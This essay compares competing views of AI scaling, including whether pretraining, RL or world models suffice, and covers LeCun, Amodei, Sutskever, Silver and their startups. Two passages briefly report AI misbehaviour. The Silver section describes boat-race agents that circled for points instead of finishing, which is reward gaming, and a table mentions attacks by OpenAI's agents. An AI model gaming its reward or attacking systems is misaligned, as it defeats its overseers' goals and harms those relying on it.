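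Models can also correct themselves, though not dependably. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes models that fix an error when told someone else made it but miss the same error in their own output. Adding the word "Wait" reduced this blind spot by 89.3%.

Developers can build the correction into the procedure instead. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. With 20 disks it takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move to a separate call to a language model and repeated the call until one answer led every other by k votes. If a single call is right with probability p and has one wrong alternative, the vote picks the right answer with probability

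p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At p = 0.99, a lead of four votes leaves about one error in 96 million moves, a rate low enough to finish the puzzle 99% of the time. Their system completed it without a mistake, but they had divided the task into steps beforehand, which is often the hard part of real work.

The Riemann proof is a more striking case because its first version ran to 17.4 million lines. At one unrecoverable error per million lines, the formula gives it about a one in 36 million chance of having none. Lean makes errors recoverable by exposing them, so the model can try again. The model still writes one token at a time, so autoregression was not the fatal flaw LeCun described. This holds even if, as he could answer, a model with a checker is no longer a plain language model.

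### LeCun's alternative

LeCun, like Hassabis, thinks machines lack a world model, and he wants them to learn one mainly by watching. To plan, a machine would score the outcomes of different sequences of actions and pick the best sequence. His example is a trip from New York to Paris. A high-level model plans to reach the airport, a lower-level one plans to find a taxi, and the traveler doesn't have to plan every muscle movement at the start.

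LeCun and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying to learn such models by predicting video, and he called the result "a complete failure". When a camera pans across a room, no system can predict the texture of the carpet, and trying wastes its capacity. He proposes instead the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Two networks compress the input so far and what comes next into separate summaries, which can omit unpredictable details, and a third network predicts the second summary from the first.

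If both summaries were always the same list of zeros, the prediction would be perfect but useless, so LeCun's training objective also rewards summaries that retain information about the input.

According to Transformer, a robot using Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that preprints from LeCun's circle in May supported the idea behind JEPA but also found current models brittle. Systems that generate video have meanwhile improved a lot. Google's Genie 3 creates realistic interactive worlds, but an agent can stay in one for only a few minutes and do little there. World Labs, which makes a similar system, says such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is", which is close to LeCun's complaint.

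### The new companies

AMI raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Nvidia and Samsung were among the investors. Fortune (2025) describes AMI's goal as AI that understands physics, keeps a persistent memory and plans complex actions. LeCun says the company's prototypes have "some level of common sense", in remarks that the Singapore Economic Development Board published. Outsiders can't easily check this claim. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch story, names AMI as a prime example of secrecy among these companies.

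David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research and was first author of *Reward is enough*, now runs Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history. Four of the six new cofounders also came from DeepMind. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, written by Huang and Lin for the company's investor Sequoia, sums up the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." An agent is meant to discover everything from the consequences of its own actions in a simulated world.

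Silver's precedent is AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess without studying human games. But the rules of chess supply a perfect simulation and a definite winner. For most human activities, someone would have to build the simulation and choose the reward. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents rewarded for points in a boat race drove in circles to collect them and never finished the race. Ineffable has no product yet and has not announced results showing whether its method works outside games.

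The two best-funded approaches also conflict, so evidence for one would not automatically support the other. In his slides, LeCun advises researchers to "Abandon Reinforcement Learning" in favor of planning with a world model, and to use reinforcement learning only to make corrections when a plan fails. Silver wants to use reinforcement learning for everything.

Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind researcher, runs Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March. He compares a language model to a net. In his view, more data and parameters make the net denser but leave some holes, and new concepts lie in those holes. Like Marcus, he wants to combine neural networks with symbols. The company says its system proposed a strong, light and flexible sheet patterned on a butterfly's wing. When two journalists at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced something similar,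 so the example doesn't show that symbols were necessary.

| | Does more compute help? | Is language-model pretraining enough? | Is any known method enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Yes | No | No, though he has a design |
| Silver | Yes | No, and he plans to do without it | Unclear, since he may need new learning algorithms |
| Cao | Yes, up to a point | No, at least for new concepts | Unclear, since he wants to combine known approaches |

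Sutskever's answers for Safe Superintelligence would be yes, no and no.

Most of these founders are preparing to scale. Ineffable has a computing deal with Google Cloud, and Kahn reports that one cofounder leads compute and infrastructure strategy. LeCun's comparison with the child is an argument for more data, and he notes in his slides that people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every 30 minutes. Oliver Cameron, who heads the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which implies that the models should improve as they grow. Odyssey has raised $310 million, and World Labs has raised $1 billion.

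Their dispute with Amodei and Altman is therefore mostly about what to scale. Silver would scale an agent's experience, and LeCun would scale observation of the physical world. Neither approach has a published scaling curve like those for language models, so investors are paying for scale before anyone has shown how much it improves these methods. Suitable data may be scarce too. YouTube has plenty of video, but little of it shows everyday chores from the point of view of the person doing them, so some startups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

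### LeCun's list, two and a half years later

In March 2024, LeCun's slides listed what language models were not good for. Several items have since become ordinary uses.

| LeCun's item | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Using tools such as search engines and calculators | Routine |
| Taking recent information into account | Routine with a search tool, though the parameters stay fixed |
| Mathematics | Models prove major conjectures |
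| Reasoning and planning | Strong, especially where a program can check the work, but uneven |
| Factual and consistent answers | Much better, but models still invent facts |
| Behaving properly | Unsolved, as the attacks by OpenAI's agents showed |

The same slides included a prompt for Meta's image generator to draw a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis with the help of an intelligent robot, 32 months before the hypothesis was proved.

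LeCun was also wrong about how reasoning would arrive. He told Fridman that a language model spends the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question, and so can't stop to think. He expected the blueprint of systems that plan their answers to be "extremely different" from that of autoregressive models. Developers instead trained autoregressive models to write more tokens when a problem is hard, so the models spend more computation on it.

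His claim that pretraining is not enough has held up better, because the models that overcame these weaknesses were also trained with reinforcement learning, and many use tools.

LeCun's physical examples have held up best. He noted that a 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours and a 10-year-old can learn to load a dishwasher in minutes. Waymo's cars drive themselves, but their AI is not a language model and has covered more than 200 million miles, hundreds of human lifetimes of driving. Work on persistent memory is also unfinished.

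In a May 2023 talk, LeCun predicted that autoregressive language models had a shelf life of about five years, which would end in about 2028, according to notes in *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (bitdribble, 2023). PPC Land reports that he was still calling autoregressive models doomed in September 2025. In July 2026, he granted that they are useful and handle symbols well, but still said they won't lead to real intelligence, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

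## The statements compared on the four questions

LeCun says that scale isn't enough and Amodei says that it may be, but they mean different things by "scale". LeCun means bigger language models and more text, while Amodei means more compute applied to any objective that works. The table gives each speaker's answers to the four questions and what each of them would make larger.

| | What is scaled | Loss or abilities? | How general is the result? | Does architecture matter? | Is scale enough? |
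|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branwen | Networks, data, compute and variety of tasks | Loss in numbers, abilities without them | Intelligence in general | It must be scalable; beyond that, mostly for efficiency | Yes, but not with text alone |
| De Freitas | Models, plus memory, speed, data and kinds of input | Abilities | AGI | Yes, he wanted designs with better memory | Yes, after research on a list of "scaling challenges" |
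| Amodei | Compute, data and training time, with any scalable objective | Loss is predictable, single abilities much less so | Nobel-level work, with some doubt about tasks nobody can check | Yes in 2023, not mentioned in 2026 | It "may just be enough" |
| Sutskever before 2025 | Pretraining | Abilities, through good prediction | Very far | AGI would probably take another form | Probably not |
| Sutskever from 2025 | Pretraining; he wouldn't call RL scaling | Abilities outside of tests | Much narrower than test scores suggest | A missing principle of learning matters more | No |
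| Altman | Training compute, data and inference compute | "Intelligence", without a unit | Human level in many fields | Not part of his rule | Known methods are, but he also credits ideas |
| Aschenbrenner | Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency | Abilities, compared with school ages | Any job a person can do remotely | A better design counts as more compute | Only with a steady supply of new algorithms |
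| Hassabis | Current systems, as far as they will go | Abilities | Everything a human mind can do, including new theories | Left open | Perhaps, but he expects to need one or two breakthroughs |
| LeCun | In his alternative, observation of the physical world | Abilities | Language models are useful but not general | Yes, it is his main objection | No |

Only Branwen and Amodei say anything precise about loss, and both admit that they can't use it to predict particular abilities. The others mostly make claims about abilities directly.

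### Architecture and objective

Branwen and Amodei both thought the transformer was good enough to scale, but they disagreed about what would have happened without it. Branwen thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too. In a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he mentioned papers that found close similarities between transformers and older designs, which he took as a sign that the transformer's advantage is something like being easier to train on current chips, not a new kind of ability. In Patel's *The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said that a recurrent network's slope would be different, and that some things are very hard to represent without the transformer's ability to look far back.

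If efficiency is the only difference, a recurrent network might need ten times the compute of a transformer at every size, which a rich company could pay for. If the recurrent network also has a shallower slope, that multiple grows with scale. For example, suppose the transformer has GPT-3's exponent of 0.048, the recurrent network has an invented exponent of 0.040, and both have the same loss at one petaflop/s-day. To match a transformer trained with C petaflop/s-days, the recurrent network then needs C^(0.048/0.040), or C^1.2. That is about 5 times as much compute at GPT-3's scale, 20 times at a thousand times that scale, and 80 times at a million times that scale.

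Kaplan's finding that LSTMs fall behind late in a passage fits Amodei's view better than Branwen's. Since transformers exist, the disagreement now matters mainly for what transformers do badly. More compute should make up for most of those weaknesses if Branwen is right, but some may need a new design, as de Freitas thought memory did, if Amodei's 2023 answer is right.

The two also differ in how much they rely on next-word prediction. Branwen's main explanation of why abilities appear depends on it, so he would lose that explanation if prediction stopped improving, although the strong hypothesis also covers other tasks and data. For Amodei, prediction was just the most convenient objective. He told Patel that in 2020 he had wondered whether it would be more efficient to start adding RL, perhaps as much as pretraining, and that he was surprised by how much further prediction went. In Patel's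 *We are near the end of the exponential*, he explicitly included both objective rewards, as in mathematics and code, and more subjective ones, such as those based on human feedback.

Allowing any objective makes the hypothesis harder to refute but leaves more to explain. Branwen could explain why one objective should produce many abilities by pointing out that the web covers nearly every subject. There is no similar explanation for why rewarding correct contest answers should do the same. Anyone who expects general intelligence from RL has to show that the training tasks are varied enough to require it, as Silver and colleagues tried to do with their squirrel example.

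In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that more pretraining makes a model better at everything "more or less uniformly", which encouraged people to associate it with AGI. With RL, he said, developers have to choose what to train.

Even pretraining was less uniform than Amodei had expected. In 2023 he said that models might already be better than people at writing a page without the letter E, but still made silly mistakes in fairly simple proofs. He concluded that the range of human ability is wide and that models reach it at different times for different tasks. In *Three Observations*, Altman likewise predicted that software agents would be "great at some things but surprisingly bad at others". His log rule can't represent this unevenness because it uses a single number for intelligence.

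### What scale will not bring

Amodei says most clearly that he doesn't expect prediction to supply values. Branwen argues in his appendix to *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a model trained on human writing learns to imitate people who plan and act, and that it can play an evil character as easily as a good one. He also doubts that removing human writing from the data would reliably prevent goal-directed behavior. Neither gives a reason to expect that scale alone would make a model kinder.

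Sutskever connects values to his main complaint about current models, which is that they generalize unreliably. He suggested to Patel that an AI's ability to learn human values and its ability to act on them are both fragile, and that both may be examples of the same problem. If so, a better way of learning would also help with values. On Amodei's account, a model could generalize perfectly and still need separate training in values.

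De Freitas listed "safer" alongside "bigger", which makes safety part of the work of scaling. Altman was concerned with who benefits. He wrote that technological progress doesn't seem to guarantee greater equality, and that the balance of power between capital and labor could easily go wrong. Aschenbrenner's count of orders of magnitude doesn't include values. So when any of these speakers suggests that scale or known methods will be enough, they are mainly making a claim about ability.

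### The lists of further needs

Nearly everyone who thinks that scale is enough, or might be, also lists other things that AI will need. Most of these lists include lasting memory, or learning that continues after training, though under different names. De Freitas called better memory a scaling challenge. Aschenbrenner listed the lack of long-term memory among the ways in which models are "hobbled". Hassabis considers continual learning an unsolved problem and a possible breakthrough. Branwen predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that continual learning would happen naturally if training continued on new data.

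The number of gaps on a list also depends on how they are named. The post *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* notes that Hassabis sometimes seems to use "long-term memory" and "continual learning" interchangeably, so a reader could count one gap as two.

Part of the dispute about whether scale is enough is therefore about how to classify a solution to this problem. If longer prompts solve it, almost anyone would call that scaling. If developers only have to keep training their models after release, Branwen was right. If it takes a new learning algorithm, Hassabis could call that one of his breakthroughs, while de Freitas could say researchers had solved a scaling challenge.

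Press summaries can make the question even less clear. Business Insider reports that Hassabis expects scaling alone to be enough for AGI, but also that he thinks AGI will probably take one or two more breakthroughs, which contradicts the first claim. In the quoted words, he said only that scaling "could be the entirety of the AGI system".

### One example: better mathematics through RL

Suppose a pretrained language model solves 30% of a set of contest problems. Its developer then trains it with RL on other problems whose answers a program can check, and it solves 60% of the original set. The developer has not enlarged the network or trained it on new web text. Companies have produced gains of this kind since 2024, but only some of the statements would have led a reader to expect them.

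Amodei's wording predicts the gain. He counts RL as an objective that can scale, so RL training with more compute should improve the trained skill. He can also fairly say he didn't add RL afterwards. He told Patel that his original document wasn't about language models in particular, and that people were already scaling up RL in games such as Go and Dota. But he lists the ingredients without specifying how large the gain will be.

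Branwen's argument about prediction is merely compatible with it, because the argument concerns what a model learns from text. His strong hypothesis comes closer to implying it. He described OpenAI's bet as putting simple RL algorithms on top of large, simple networks, and he imagined a future agent training on thousands of tasks, "such as coding". In May 2022 he went further and asked whether mathematics might be the next surprise. Language models were getting good at code and written reasoning, and he thought combining them with search and more compute might soon transform automated theorem proving, after a painful and expensive start. The forecast was good, but he listed it under "wildcards" rather than presenting it as a consequence of the hypothesis.

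De Freitas's thread is also consistent with the gain. His item "on/offline" suggests learning from experience as well as from recordings, and he thought large networks would have no trouble with symbols. But he didn't indicate how well such training would work.

Sutskever's statements before 2025 are consistent with treating RL as a step beyond pretraining, since he expected the next paradigm to combine older ideas. Since 2025 he would count it as something new. He also expects its benefit to stay narrow, and he suggested to Patel that RL might make models "a little too single-minded". He gives little weight to a higher score in mathematics unless the model also gets better at something else.

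Altman's log rule predicts an improvement, but one much smaller than the 30-point gain. Suppose the RL adds 4% to the training compute, close to the share Khatri's team gives for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. That is log₁₀(1.04), or 0.017, of a tenfold step. If a full step is worth 10 points, the rule predicts a gain of less than 0.2 points. The model probably also writes longer answers, and Altman counts that compute too, but ten times as much of it would add only another 10 points at the same rate. Fitting the result requires changing the rule's constants, which means that the training method had an effect that the quantity of resources can't explain.

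Aschenbrenner expected a gain of this kind but left it out of his total. In the *From GPT-4 to AGI* chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he recalled that AlphaGo first imitated human experts and then played millions of games against itself. He called finding the equivalent of that second step for language models a key research problem. He compared it to a student trying the exercises in a mathematics textbook, failing, and trying again until the material makes sense, rather than just skimming the book. He also reported that improvements made after pretraining had raised GPT-4's score on the MATH benchmark from about 50% to 72%. He counted such gains as "unhobbling", in addition to the growth in effective compute.

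Hassabis's statement is consistent with the gain but doesn't depend on it. He wants to push current systems as far as possible, and DeepMind's AlphaZero also learned from rewards. But he is waiting for original theories, and solving set problems doesn't produce them.

LeCun wrote that making models bigger and training them on more data would not fix their weak reasoning. Read strictly, that claim allows that a different kind of training could improve their reasoning. His advice to abandon RL is harder to defend, as is his forecast that systems able to plan their answers would need a very different design.

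Almost every statement is consistent with better mathematics scores, so those scores are little help in choosing between the statements. Testing skills the developer didn't train would be more useful. If the same model also became better at planning a long negotiation, that would support Amodei's expectation that RL will generalize and count against Sutskever's comparison with a student who has only practised for contests. The uneven transfer that Cheng and colleagues found doesn't clearly favor either view.

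### How "scale" came to mean more

In 2020, scale mostly meant parameters, data and training compute. Branwen also included the variety of tasks, but treated better algorithms and the time a model spends answering as separate. In one footnote, he estimated that a program like AlphaGo could gain several hundred Elo points, where a 400-point lead means odds of about ten to one, if copies of the finished network searched through possible moves. This search uses inference compute, but he listed the gain as a bonus that comes with a trained model.

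He treated better algorithms and hardware as a matter of cost. He cited an estimate that the price of a given level of performance halves every 16 months. From this he calculated that a model able to predict text as well as people would have cost about $10 trillion in 2020 and would cost about $1 billion in 2038. His figure for human performance was unreliable, but the calculation shows that he saw algorithms as a way to make scale affordable rather than as part of scale.

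The meaning of "scaling" began to change in 2022. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen predicted that parameter counts would stop growing in dense transformers, which use all their parameters for every token. Chinchilla had shown that existing models needed more training data rather than more parameters. He expected scaling to continue without growth in parameter count, its most visible ingredient. In the same month, de Freitas added memory, speed and new kinds of data to the list of things to scale.

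Two years later, Aschenbrenner included algorithms in the total. He kept unhobbling separate but gave rough compute values for it. He reported that people liked a small model's answers, after training on human feedback, as much as those of a model more than 100 times larger without such training. He also cited an Epoch AI survey that found techniques such as tool use were typically worth 5 to 30 times the compute on many benchmarks. Altman added inference compute in 2025, and in 2026 Amodei described RL as the same scaling seen in pretraining.

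Not everyone has adopted the wider meaning. Sutskever imagined someone finding a new way of training models and asked, "Is this scaling or is it just using your resources?" In November 2026, Genewein still discussed "Scaling models and data" separately from paradigm shifts, self-improvement and coordination between agents.

The wider meaning matches what companies have done. Larger pretraining runs alone don't explain the progress since 2024, so anyone who kept the 2020 meaning would have to credit much of that progress to something other than scale. The wider meaning also helps with forecasting, because progress can continue when one resource runs short, for example if RL makes up for a shortage of web text.

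But the claim is now harder to test. Branwen could predict a loss of about 1.24 at a thousand times GPT-3's compute, and a carefully measured 1.6 on the same kind of text would have shown that the curve was wrong. If RL, longer answers and new algorithms all count as scale, a forecaster can wait to see which of them worked and then credit scale for the result.

Converting everything into compute doesn't solve this, because the conversion rate depends on the test. Training on human feedback may be worth a hundredfold increase in model size when people rate the answers, but it is probably worth nothing when the test is predicting ordinary web text. Situational Awareness reports that the cost of answering about half of the MATH problems correctly fell almost 1,000-fold in less than two years, while Aschenbrenner's general trend for algorithmic efficiency is about tenfold over two years. He warns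 that savings in running a model may not match savings in training one, but a single figure for effective compute still can't describe both.

The claim has also changed from "networks become intelligent as they grow" to "AI will keep improving as companies add compute, data, RL and better algorithms", which is mostly about companies and the people who work for them. Someone could accept the later claim and still doubt that simple networks become generally intelligent just by growing. The later claim is more likely to be true, but mainly because it rules out less.

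A speaker who defines scale broadly can still make a precise forecast by naming the training method, the resource and the expected score in advance. Khatri's team did this for the second half of an RL training run.

### Money and strategy

Most of these speakers had a business interest in being right. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025, and the company needs customers and investors to believe that its models will keep improving. Altman, whose company needs large investments, ended his three observations with a reason to keep increasing investment exponentially.

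Sutskever told Patel that SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta offered to buy it, and he turned the offer down. If research matters more than scale, that helps a company like SSI, which has less compute than its rivals. Hassabis runs Isomorphic Labs, which raised $2.1 billion in May 2026, according to 澎湃新闻. LeCun has a company built around his alternative, Aschenbrenner has a fund that bets on AI, and de Freitas was defending a project he had overseen. Branwen is the exception, since he was writing as an essayist and had no AI company to finance.

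The proponents' financial interests don't refute their statements. People often take a financial risk because they already believe something, which is how Branwen describes OpenAI's bet on scaling. Amodei formed his view years before Anthropic existed. Sutskever was still at OpenAI, which was selling the existing form of AI, when he said that AGI would probably take a different form. These earlier statements deserve extra weight because the speakers' later interests can't explain them.

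Proponents' financial interests are a bigger concern where their wording is vague. Altman promises continuous gains but doesn't say how large they will be, so even a tiny improvement would fit his rule. Sutskever says he has ideas about the missing principle but can't discuss them. An investor in either company would need these details to judge whether the claim was right.
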